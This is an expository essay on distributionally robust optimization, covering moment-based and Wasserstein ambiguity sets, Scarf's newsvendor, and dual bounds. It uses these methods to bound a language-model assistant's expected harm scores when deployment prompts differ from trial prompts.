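# What distributionally robust optimization can and cannot offer AI safety under distribution shift

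## What distributionally robust optimization is and what safety asks of it

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probabilities involved are uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the decision whose worst expected loss across that set is lowest. The method comes from operations research and has since spread to statistics and machine learning. It is appealing for AI safety because researchers test a system on one collection of inputs and the public then uses it on another.

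A developer is about to release an assistant built on a language model. During a trial, the developer logged N prompts, ran the assistant on each, and had a classifier score every output for harm from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). The average score was low. The developer now wants a bound on the average harm score after release, when the prompts will come from people who were not in the trial.

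### Three optimization problems

Write $\theta$ for the decision, here the version of the assistant to release, and $\ell(\theta,x)$ for the loss when that version meets prompt $x$. The loss is the harm score, perhaps with a charge for needless refusals, since otherwise an assistant that refuses everything would always win. If the developer knew the distribution $P$ of prompts after release, the task would be to minimise the expected loss:

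$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta,X)\big].$$

This is a stochastic program, a form that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to two independent papers of 1955. Nobody knows $P$, so ordinary machine learning solves the same problem with a stand-in, the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N logged prompts a weight of 1/N. Minimising makes errors in the stand-in worse, because the version with the best trial score got that score partly by chance on those particular prompts. Statisticians call this overfitting, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

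Robust optimization throws the probabilities away. The developer names a set $\mathcal{X}$ of prompts that might arrive and guards against the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\; \ell(\theta,x).$$

A bound of this kind holds for every prompt in $\mathcal{X}$, however often people send it. But it is close to useless for an open-ended assistant. If a single prompt in $\mathcal{X}$ elicits a maximally harmful answer, the worst-case harm score is 1, which the developer already knew.

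DRO keeps the probabilities and lets them vary within the ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,X)\big].$$

Stochastic programming and robust optimization are both special cases of DRO. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the true distribution $P$, DRO reduces to the stochastic program. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution on $\mathcal{X}$ (a "support-only" set, because it fixes only the possible inputs), DRO reduces to robust optimization, because the worst-case expected loss is then $\sup_x \ell(\theta,x)$. It cannot be higher, since an average never exceeds the largest value that goes into it. It cannot be lower, since for each prompt $x$ the set includes the distribution that always produces $x$, whose expected loss is $\ell(\theta,x)$. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, accordingly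 place DRO between the two older methods, at a point that depends on the ambiguity set.

A hypothetical example shows that the choice matters. Suppose there are three types of prompt, all prompts within a type have the same loss, and the developer believes that at most 4 percentage points of traffic will move from one type to another after release.

| Version | Ordinary prompts (90%) | Medical questions (9%) | Disguised dangerous requests (1%) | Average over the trial mix | Worst mix within 4 points | Worst single type |
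|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, permissive | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0068 | 0.0268 | 0.50 |
| B, careful | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0118 | 0.0154 | 0.10 |
| C, refuses nearly everything | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

The stochastic program picks A, robust optimization picks C, and DRO picks B. For A and B, the worst-case distribution turns 4 points of ordinary traffic into disguised requests.

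A developer with only one finished assistant has nothing left to minimise, so the relevant part of the DRO problem is the inner one, the supremum over $Q$. Kuhn and colleagues call this "nature's subproblem" and regard it as the feature that sets DRO apart. Its value is an upper limit on expected harm under every distribution in the set, which is most of what safety work needs from DRO.

### Sampling error and shift

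The trial average can mislead the developer in two ways. The log may be too small a sample of the right distribution, which is sampling error. It may also come from the wrong distribution because people who use the assistant after release ask for different things than the trial users did, which is distribution shift.

Sampling error is easier to deal with than shift. For a fixed assistant and independent prompts, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result on averages of bounded quantities) implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average harm score exceeds the observed one by no more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$. At 95% confidence, that margin is about 0.012 with 10,000 prompts and about 0.0012 with a million. More data from the trial does not reduce the error from shift in this way, because a million prompts from software engineers give a very precise estimate only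 of how the assistant treats software engineers.

The same DRO formula can guard against both overfitting and distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the two together because in both cases the mismatch appears only after the decision. The developer draws an ambiguity set around the empirical distribution and chooses its radius, the largest distance from the centre that the set allows. To handle sampling error, the set only needs to include the distribution that produced the log, and the necessary radius shrinks as N grows. To handle shift, it has to include the deployment distribution, and increasing N does not bring that distribution any closer.

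DRO's advertised purpose is usually shift. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), for instance, lists it among the techniques for a mismatch between training and deployment. The classical theorems are mostly about sampling error. A typical one, in the form that Kuhn and colleagues give, provides a number $\hat{L}_N$, computed from the data, such that

$$\mathbb{P}_0^N\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}_0}\big[\ell(\hat{\theta}_N,X)\big]\le \hat{L}_N\Big]\ge 1-\eta .$$

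Here $\hat{\theta}_N$ is the decision made from N samples and $\eta$ is the permitted chance of error. $\mathbb{P}_0$ appears twice because the decision is evaluated on the same distribution that generated the data. Their survey explicitly leaves guarantees for a different target distribution out of its statistical chapter. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing bounds need the radius to vanish as the sample grows, which makes DRO a tool against overfitting and leaves substantial shifts uncovered. Other work keeps the radius fixed, but it mostly bounds the worst case over the set rather than the decision's performance under one particular target.

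Li and colleagues supply a bound for that target. Rearranged so that the loss after deployment stands alone on the left, it reads

$$\text{deployment loss}\;\le\; J_S+\Lambda_r+L\cdot \mathrm{dist}(P_T,\mathcal{U}_r)+\text{sampling error}.$$

$J_S$ is the lowest expected loss any decision could achieve on the source distribution, which generated the data. $\Lambda_r$ is the extra loss that the worst case at radius $r$ adds to the decision that achieves $J_S$. The next term is the Lipschitz constant $L$ times the distance from the deployment distribution $P_T$ to the nearest member of the ambiguity set. $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of distance between inputs. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball, which measures the distance between distributions by how much probability must move between inputs and how far. As $r$ grows, the distance from $P_T$ to the set shrinks, reaching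 zero once the set contains $P_T$, while $\Lambda_r$ never falls. A good radius balances these two effects, and finding it takes outside knowledge of how large the shift will be. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is "generally impossible", and find that DRO does best when its user knows the size of the shift but not its direction.

Some of the log may also be corrupt, because the classifier misjudged an output or someone planted prompts. DRO does not address this source of error and may make it worse. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, separate this contamination, which happens before the decision, from the shift that comes after it. They warn that several kinds of DRO put extra weight on extreme data points, which is where the bad records tend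 to be. Blanchet and colleagues describe classical robust statistics as taking the opposite approach. The statistician acts after the corruption has happened and can be optimistic, looking for the most favourable clean distribution that could lie behind the corrupt data.

### Kinds of shift

"Deployment differs from the data" covers several situations, and a method that handles one may be helpless in another.

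Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right response to each input stays the same. For example, suppose few of the trial users had small children, but after release many people ask how much ibuprofen a two-year-old can have. The correct dose has not changed, so if the log contains enough of these questions, the developer can estimate the new average by giving them more weight.

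Under conditional shift, the right response to a given input changes, or the harm caused by a given response does. For example, a model's answer to "Is bagged spinach safe to eat?" may be harmless during a trial but dangerous a month later, after an outbreak of food poisoning from bagged spinach. Reweighting the harm scores from the trial cannot reveal this, because the scores themselves are out of date.

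Group shift is a change in the shares of identifiable groups, with behaviour inside each group held constant. Suppose 1% of prompts were in Swahili during the trial and 20% are after release. A Swahili question about whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy gets the same answer as before, but if the assistant is worse in Swahili, average harm rises. Since the language is visible in the prompt, this is a special case of covariate shift. Group shift is no longer covariate shift when the prompt doesn't reveal the group. For example, a student and a poisoner may type the same question about a toxin, and if the share of poisoners rises, the expected harm from that text rises too. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) uses the term label shift for a closely related pattern, in which the mix of outcomes changes while the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. For a developer who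 sees only the text, that amounts to a conditional shift.

### From newsvendors to AI safety

The usual starting point is Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing the demand. Scarf supposed that the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order with the highest average profit under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance. A year later, Abraham Charnes and William Cooper published "Chance-constrained programming", which followed a paper they wrote with Gifford Symonds on planning for heating oil (both cited in Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022, *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*). A chance constraint limits the probability that a requirement fails, whereas Scarf's problem concerned average profit.

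A. L. Soyster proposed robust optimization in 1973, but according to Kuhn and colleagues, researchers then neglected the idea until the late 1990s. The name "distributionally robust optimization" caught on after Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye used it in 2010 for sets of distributions built from estimated means and variances. These sets always include some wildly implausible distributions, so in the 2010s researchers turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data. Wasserstein distance became a leading way to define that closeness late in the decade, after work by Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn, among others.

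AI safety researchers took up distribution shift as a problem of their own in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues gave it a section in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was a cleaning robot that learns on factory floors to use harsh chemicals and then goes to work in an office. They objected to the "extremely brittle implicit contract" behind most machine learning, under which a system need only perform well if training and test distributions are identical. They called the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable, so that a system relying on it could fail silently. They also asked for models that could estimate bounds on their own performance on novel distributions. In the section on safe exploration, they pointed to methods that optimise worst-case performance or keep the probability of very bad performance small, and remarked that nobody had yet tried these with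 deep neural networks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still draws on the 2016 list.

### Three questions for any guarantee

Suppose the developer now has a DRO certificate that the expected harm score is at most 0.02 under every distribution in the set $\mathcal{U}$. The mathematics can't establish whether the deployment distribution is in $\mathcal{U}$, because that depends on what people will type next month. After release, the developer can catch some covariate shift by comparing new prompts with old ones. Conditional shift is harder to catch, because someone has to judge the new outputs afresh to detect it.

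The worst case is hard to compute for a language model. It is a supremum over infinitely many distributions, and much of DRO theory consists of ways to reduce that supremum to a finite problem. These reductions need structure in the loss, which here depends on the behavior of a very large network that isn't known to have such structure. Searching for bad prompts can establish only a lower bound on the worst case. If a search finds an expected harm of 0.3, the worst case is at least 0.3, but it could be higher, even if further searches find nothing worse.

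The bound must also be low enough to matter. Harm scores cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 is uninformative. Even 0.02 may be far too high. If the score is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and the assistant answers a million prompts a day, a bound of 0.02 allows 20,000 harmful outputs daily. Keeping the bound low conflicts with coverage, because the easiest way to include the deployment distribution in the set is to make the set bigger, which can raise the bound. For version B in the table, a shift of up to 4 points gave a bound of 0.0154. Allowing 20 points raises it to 0.0298, and allowing any mix raises it to 0.10, the loss on the worst type of prompt.

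## Ambiguity sets built from means and variances

The oldest way to specify an ambiguity set is to fix a few averages that every member must match. Statisticians call such averages moments. The first moment of a random quantity $Z$ is its mean, the second is the mean of $Z^2$, and together they determine the variance. In the general form that Kuhn and colleagues give, a moment ambiguity set is

$$\mathcal{U}=\big\{Q\ \text{on}\ \mathcal{Z}\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[f(Z)]\in\mathcal{F}\big\}.$$

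Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the largest support the developer allows, $f$ lists the quantities to average, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the values those averages may take. If $\mathcal{F}$ is a single point, the developer claims to know the averages exactly. Apart from these limits on its support and averages, $Q$ can have any shape.

For most of the discussion below, $Z$ is the harm score of one output. Suppose the scores in the trial log have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the developer counts any score of 0.5 or more as a serious failure. The developer wants to bound the share of outputs that are serious failures, using only the mean and standard deviation.

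### Markov's and Chebyshev's inequalities as worst cases

The Markov set contains every distribution on the non-negative numbers with a given mean $\mu$. Let the loss be 1 when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so that the expected loss is the probability of failure. The worst case over the set is then Markov's inequality, a staple of introductory probability courses:

$$\sup_{Q}\;Q(Z\ge\tau)=\frac{\mu}{\tau}\qquad(\mu\le\tau).$$

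The failure rate can't exceed $\mu/\tau$, because the straight line $z/\tau$ is never below the loss and its average is $\mu/\tau$ under every distribution in the set. One distribution in the set reaches this bound by giving the score $\tau$ with probability $\mu/\tau$ and the score 0 otherwise. In the example, the bound is 0.02/0.5, or 4%, and in the worst-case distribution 96% of outputs score 0 and 4% score exactly 0.5.

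That distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.098, roughly twice the figure in the log. The Chebyshev set excludes it by fixing the variance as well as the mean. When $Z$ is a vector, the set fixes the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. By Chebyshev's inequality, $Z$ lies $k$ or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $1/k^2$. For $k\ge1$, a three-point distribution attains this bound, with probability $1/(2k^2)$ at each of $\mu-k\sigma$ and $\mu+k\sigma$ and the rest at $\mu$.

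A score of 0.5 is 9.6 standard deviations above the mean, so Chebyshev's bound is 1.085%. But the lowest of the three points would be a harm score of −0.46, which is impossible, and the developer has no reason to guard against unusually harmless outputs anyway. The one-sided version, Cantelli's inequality, is slightly tighter:

$$\sup_{Q}\;Q(Z\ge\mu+k\sigma)=\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

With $k=9.6$ this is 1/93.16, or about 1.07%. The worst-case distribution has two points, $\mu+k\sigma$ and $\mu-\sigma/k$:

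| Harm score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0.0148 | 98.93% |
| 0.5 | 1.07% |

This distribution has mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.05, as required. Both of its scores lie between 0 and 1, so constraining harm scores to that range would not lower the bound. The proof resembles that of Markov's inequality, with a parabola in place of the line. If $a$ is the lower score, the parabola $\big((z-a)/(\tau-a)\big)^2$ equals the loss at $a$ and $\tau$ and is never below it. Its average depends only on the mean and variance, and equals $1/(1+k^2)$.

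A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the failure rate near $4\times10^{-22}$. At a million outputs a day, that is one serious failure in several trillion years, compared with about 10,700 a day at the Cantelli bound. The normal distribution is a bad model of harm scores, since it would put about a third of them below zero, but the gap shows how loosely the mean and variance constrain the probability of rare events.

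### Scarf's newsvendor

Scarf's 1958 newsvendor, the first use of the Chebyshev set in this kind of problem, faces a decision about averages rather than a bound on rare failures. The vendor buys copies at cost $c$, sells them at price $p$ and gets nothing for leftovers. With a known demand distribution, the best order is the one that demand stays within with probability $\eta=1-c/p$, the critical ratio. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, set out Scarf's answer for a vendor who knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

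$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}.$$

The formula applies when $\eta$ exceeds $\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. Below that, the vendor should order nothing. As *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) points out, the order exceeds expected demand when a sold copy earns more than an unsold copy loses, and falls below it when a sold copy earns less.

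Suppose mean demand is 100 copies with a standard deviation of 20, and each copy costs \$1 and sells for \$10. The critical ratio is 0.9 and the robust order is about 127. Against that order, the worst-case distribution gives a 90% chance that demand is only 93, which leaves copies unsold, and a 10% chance that it is 160. A vendor who assumed normal demand would order about 126, so not knowing the distribution's shape barely changes the order here. If each copy costs ten cents instead, the critical ratio rises to 0.99, and the robust order rises to 198, compared with 147 under normal demand. Scarf noticed the same pattern, with the two orders close for critical ratios between 0.05 and 0.95 and the robust order larger above that.

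Critics object that real demand never takes just two values, so the vendor is guarding against something that cannot happen. Das and colleagues reply that only the order matters in practice. They show that Scarf's order would also be optimal for a vendor who knew that demand followed a particular heavy-tailed distribution, a censored Student-t with infinite variance. In their numerical experiments at high critical ratios, they mixed a little heavy-tailed demand into an exponential or lognormal distribution, and the robust order then did better than the order tuned to the unmixed distribution. This is a good defence of using the method to make decisions, but it helps less with a safety certificate, where the user relies on the bound itself and an implausible worst case makes that bound needlessly high.

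### When the moments are estimates

The 0.02 and 0.05 come from a finite log, so the true moments differ from them somewhat. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, allow for this with two size parameters, $\gamma_1\ge0$ and $\gamma_2\ge1$. Given an estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, their set contains every $Q$ on the support with

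$$(\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

For a single harm score, the left-hand condition keeps the true mean within $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ estimated standard deviations of $\hat\mu$. The right-hand condition keeps the average squared distance from $\hat\mu$ below $\gamma_2$ times the estimated variance. Neither condition sets a lower limit on the spread. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) describes problems of this type as having an outer layer that picks the worst location and dispersion and an inner layer that picks the worst shape given those.

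Delage and Ye derive thresholds $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for which the set contains the distribution behind the data with any desired confidence, assuming that no observation can lie more than $R$ standard deviations from the mean. For the harm score, $R$ is 19.6 because a score of 1 is possible, and a large $R$ makes the thresholds loose. The formulas, reproduced in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (2022), also require a sample large enough to make a denominator positive. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) interprets the set as the distributions that a hypothesis test would not reject. It calls the original thresholds potentially too conservative and replaces them with smaller ones from the bootstrap, which recomputes the moments on resampled data.

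A simpler formula for $\gamma_1$, which holds for normal data and approximately for large samples, gives about 0.0004 for 10,000 logged outputs at 95% confidence. This allows the true mean to differ from 0.02 by about 0.001, which accounts only for sampling error. To include a deployment distribution with twice the mean, the set needs a $\gamma_1$ of at least 0.16, about 400 times larger, and the developer has no basis in the trial log for choosing that value.

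### The same bound after a shift

The 1.07% bound holds after release only if the scores still have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the mean doubles, the new bound depends on how the scores changed, because their standard deviation usually changes too.

| After release | Mean | Standard deviation | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.07% |
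| Every score rises by 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.17% |
| Twice as many outputs score above zero, with the same spread of scores among them | 0.04 | 0.065 | 1.95% |
| Every score doubles | 0.04 | 0.10 | 4.51% |
| Mean doubles, standard deviation unknown | 0.04 | unknown | 8% (Markov) |

Doubling the mean alone barely changes the Cantelli bound. Most of the increase in the bound comes from the greater spread, which a developer who monitors only the average harm score would miss.

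The developer could instead commit to ranges for the mean and standard deviation. If the mean is at most 0.04 and the standard deviation at most 0.10, the bound is 4.51%, the value when both are at their limits. A Delage–Ye set with $\gamma_1=0.16$ and $\gamma_2=4.16$ gives the same figure. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (Loureiro and Cunis, 2026) applies this approach to physical systems. It bounds the chance that a moving object, such as one in orbit, enters an unsafe region within a set time, given the moments of its starting position or only intervals for them. Wider intervals admit more distributions, so they can never lower the bound. Loureiro and Cunis criticise the usual practice of simulating from an assumed normal distribution, since the real starting distribution may differ from it. But they know the equations of motion and are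 uncertain only about where the object starts, whereas nobody has an equation that turns next month's prompts into harm scores.

### Easy to compute, slow to learn

Moment sets are popular partly because they are often easy to compute with. The supremum over distributions can be replaced by a search for a function that stays above the loss, like the line and the parabola above. Such a function has only a few coefficients to find, roughly one per moment. Delage and Ye prove that this search is efficient for a wide range of cost functions, and test the method on choosing a financial portfolio.

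Tractability depends on the loss. Checking that a candidate function stays above the loss at every possible input can be very hard. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that one worst-case risk measure is NP-hard to evaluate even for a linear loss and a known mean. The check is trivial when $Z$ is the harm score, because the loss is a single step function, but it can be very hard when $Z$ describes the prompt, because the loss then includes the whole language model.

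The number of dimensions can matter little. We can rescale a vector $Z$ so that its mean is zero and its coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. For a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) at distance $\Delta$ from the mean, the highest possible probability that $Z$ lands in it is then $1/(1+\Delta^2)$. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this bound, which is due to Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin. Its one-dimensional case is Cantelli's inequality.

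However, very different distributions can have the same mean and variance. For example, one assistant might score 0 on 86.2% of outputs and 0.145 on the rest, perhaps because it is sometimes a little rude. Another might score 0.0174 on 99.74% of outputs and 1, the maximum, on the remaining 0.26%. Both have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so any Chebyshev set that contains one distribution also contains the other.

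As the log grows, $\gamma_1$ can shrink to 0 and $\gamma_2$ to 1, but the bound for the slightly rude assistant only falls to 1.07%, although its true failure rate is zero. Kuhn and colleagues call the statistical guarantees of moment sets "relatively weak" because even exact knowledge of the true distribution would not make the worst case equal the true expected loss. Counting failures gives a much tighter bound. If none of 10,000 independent outputs reaches 0.5, the failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, again assuming no shift.

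A developer who has the whole log and worries only about sampling error should count the failures in it directly. Moments are useful to someone who has only summary figures, such as a regulator reading a company's published mean and standard deviation. Limits on the moments could also express a judgement about shift, such as "neither figure will more than double". Measuring the moments after release would be more reliable than that judgement, but anyone who scores a fresh sample of outputs to do so can also count the failures in it.

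### Harm scores or prompt embeddings

The developer could instead define the ambiguity set by fixing the mean and covariance of the embeddings of incoming prompts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, usually so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

If harm were a linear function of the embedding, the choice would make no difference. Kuhn and colleagues show that if $Z$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the weighted sum $w^\top Z$ has mean $w^\top\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, and every one-dimensional distribution with those two moments can arise from some such distribution of $Z$. But nothing suggests that harm is linear in the embedding, where a disguised request for a poison recipe may be very close to an innocent chemistry question.

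Without linearity, the mean and covariance of embeddings can leave the probability of harm almost unconstrained. For embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, rescaled as above, Marshall and Olkin's bound is 1/4,097, or about 0.024%, if all the dangerous prompts lie in one convex region at distance 64 from the mean, but rises to 100% if they lie in every direction at that distance, because a distribution spread evenly over the sphere of radius 64 has the required mean and covariance. The covariance matrix also has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, and an estimate from fewer than 4,097 prompts has no inverse, so the Delage–Ye set is undefined. The approach also needs a suitable embedding, and researchers have no agreed way to represent text for this purpose.

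Score moments don't depend on how text is embedded, and they directly describe harm as the classifier measures it. But they don't constrain the distribution of prompts. The developer can't work out the new mean score just from knowing that more teenagers will use the assistant, and has to score new outputs. Score moments also apply to only one version of the assistant, so a developer comparing ten versions needs ten sets of them. Embedding moments describe the prompts, so one set covers all ten versions if users don't change their prompts in response. The developer can also monitor embedding moments without scoring any outputs.

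That convenience has a drawback under conditional shift. After the outbreak linked to bagged spinach, people may send the same prompts in the same proportions as before. Every moment of the embeddings then stays the same while the harm from the answers rises. The moments of the classifier's scores, if measured again, would also rise, provided the classifier had information about the outbreak.

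## Ambiguity sets built from Wasserstein distance

A mean and a covariance matrix discard most of what the developer recorded during the trial. The developer could instead use the whole log as the nominal distribution and include every distribution close to it in the ambiguity set. The Wasserstein distance is one way to measure how close two distributions are. It is defined using a distance between single inputs, called the ground cost.

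### The cost of moving probability

Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare a probability distribution to a pile of dirt. If it costs $d(x,x')$ to move a unit of dirt from $x$ to $x'$, the Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of reshaping one pile into the other:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,X')\sim\pi}\big[d(X,X')\big].$$

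Each $\pi$ is a transport plan, a joint distribution that specifies how much probability moves from each $x$ to each $x'$. $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of plans that turn $P$ into $Q$. Gaspard Monge began the theory of such plans in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich formalised it in 1942.

Suppose 90% of the trial prompts are about cooking and 10% are about medicine, and that after release the shares are 80% and 20%, with nothing else changed. If every cooking prompt is at distance 0.5 from every medical one, the optimal transport plan moves 10% of the probability a distance of 0.5, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

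The ambiguity set is a ball of radius $r$ around the empirical distribution $\hat P_N$:

$$\mathcal{U}_r=\big\{Q\ \text{on}\ \mathcal{X}\;:\;W(Q,\hat P_N)\le r\big\}.$$

The radius limits the average distance that the logged prompts can move. With $r=0.05$, every prompt in the log can move by 0.05, which might cover small changes of wording. Alternatively, 10% of the prompts can move by 0.5, or 1% by 5, while the rest stay put. Unlike a set that only reweights the logged prompts, this set can also put probability on prompts that nobody sent during the trial, so it allows for what Kuhn and colleagues call "black swans" in that 2019 tutorial.

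Other versions of the distance penalize long moves more heavily. The type-$p$ distance averages $d^p$ and then takes the $p$-th root, and the type-$\infty$ distance is the longest move in the plan. At a radius of 0.05, 1% of the log can move by 5 under type 1, by 0.5 under type 2 and by only 0.05 under type $\infty$. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that the type-1 ball may contain distributions far more spread out than the data, which makes it too conservative. They also criticize the higher orders, because balls of type 2 and above exclude every distribution with infinite variance, and the type-$\infty$ ball contains only distributions that stay within $r$ of the samples. They propose intermediate distances, such as one based on the average length of the longest moves. A developer who fears that a small share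 of users will ask for something quite new has reason to prefer type 1, and the rest of this section uses type 1 unless otherwise stated.

### From a search over distributions to a price

The worst case is still a supremum over infinitely many distributions. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) derives an equivalent dual problem with a single number to choose and a separate search around each data point. The function $\ell(x)$ gives the harm score of a fixed assistant on prompt $x$.

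Every distribution in the ball arises from the log by some transport plan. The logged prompt $x_i$ has weight $1/N$, and the plan spreads that weight over new prompts according to some distribution $Q_i$. The worst case is therefore

$$\sup_{Q_1,\dots,Q_N}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(X)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[d(X,x_i)]\le r.$$

Now replace the budget with a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of distance. A plan that respects the budget leaves a non-negative amount unspent, so adding $\lambda$ times that amount cannot lower the objective. The expected harm under any distribution in the ball is then at most

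$$\lambda r+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[\ell(X)-\lambda\,d(X,x_i)\big].$$

Each expectation is no greater than the supremum of $\ell(x)-\lambda\,d(x,x_i)$ over single prompts, so the distributions $Q_i$ drop out. The resulting bound holds at every price, so the developer can pick the price that makes it lowest:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)]\;\le\;\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\,\sup_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\big[\ell(x)-\lambda\,d(x,x_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

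Under mild conditions the two sides are equal. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved this for losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Later researchers extended the result to ground costs that are not ordinary distances, and to any loss that has a finite average over the data and is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it takes the higher value where it jumps.

The inner search acts like an adversary who starts from the logged prompt $x_i$ and rewrites it to make the answer as harmful as possible, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of distance from the original. When $\lambda$ is large, the adversary leaves the prompt unchanged. As $\lambda$ falls, more distant rewrites become worth the penalty.

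A hypothetical log illustrates both sides of the equation. Every logged prompt scores 0, and a tenth of them have a neighbour at distance 0.2 that scores 0.6. The only other harmful prompts score 1 and are at distance 1 from everything in the log. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary first moves the tenth to their harmful neighbours, because this raises the score most per unit of distance. These moves use 0.02 of the budget and raise the average score by 0.06. The adversary uses the remaining 0.03 to turn another 3% of the log into prompts that score 1, so the worst case is 0.09. The dual gives the same figure at $\lambda=1$. Its first term is 0.05. Each prompt with a harmful neighbour contributes $0.6-0.2=0.4$, which adds 0.04 over a tenth of the log, and the other prompts contribute nothing.

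Standard adversarial tests, which let every input move by up to $r$, correspond to the type-$\infty$ ball. At $r=0.05$, such a test would find no harm in this example because the nearest harmful prompt is 0.2 away.

A safety bound does not require equality or the best $\lambda$, since any $\lambda$ gives a valid upper limit. But the inner searches must find the true suprema, or the computed value may be too low. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn avoid this problem when the loss is a maximum of concave functions, because the whole dual then becomes a convex program that standard software can solve. Such maxima can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, so the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues calls the assumption unrestrictive. But the approximation may need an enormous number of concave pieces when inputs have hundreds of dimensions, and a developer would have to find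 those pieces for a language model before solving the program.

### Nominal loss plus radius times Lipschitz constant

If the loss has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, there is a way around the inner search. Set the price to $\lambda=L$. The loss can rise by at most $L\,d(x,x_i)$ on the way from $x_i$ to $x$, which is exactly what the adversary pays for the move, so the adversary can do no better than to stay at $x_i$. Each inner supremum is then $\ell(x_i)$, and the dual becomes

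$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)]\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x_i)+L\,r.$$

Suppose the mean harm score in the log is 0.01, the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the radius is 0.05. Then the expected harm score is at most $0.01+2\times0.05=0.11$ under every distribution in the ball. This bound is eleven times the logged mean, and nearly all of it comes from the shift term. To lower the bound to 0.02, the developer would have to cut the radius to 0.005, which allows only 1% of the traffic to move a distance of 0.5.

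The constant $L$ means little without the ground cost. If the developer doubles all distances, $L$ halves and the radius needed to cover the same shift doubles, so the bound does not change. Choosing units that make the radius look small therefore does not tighten the bound.

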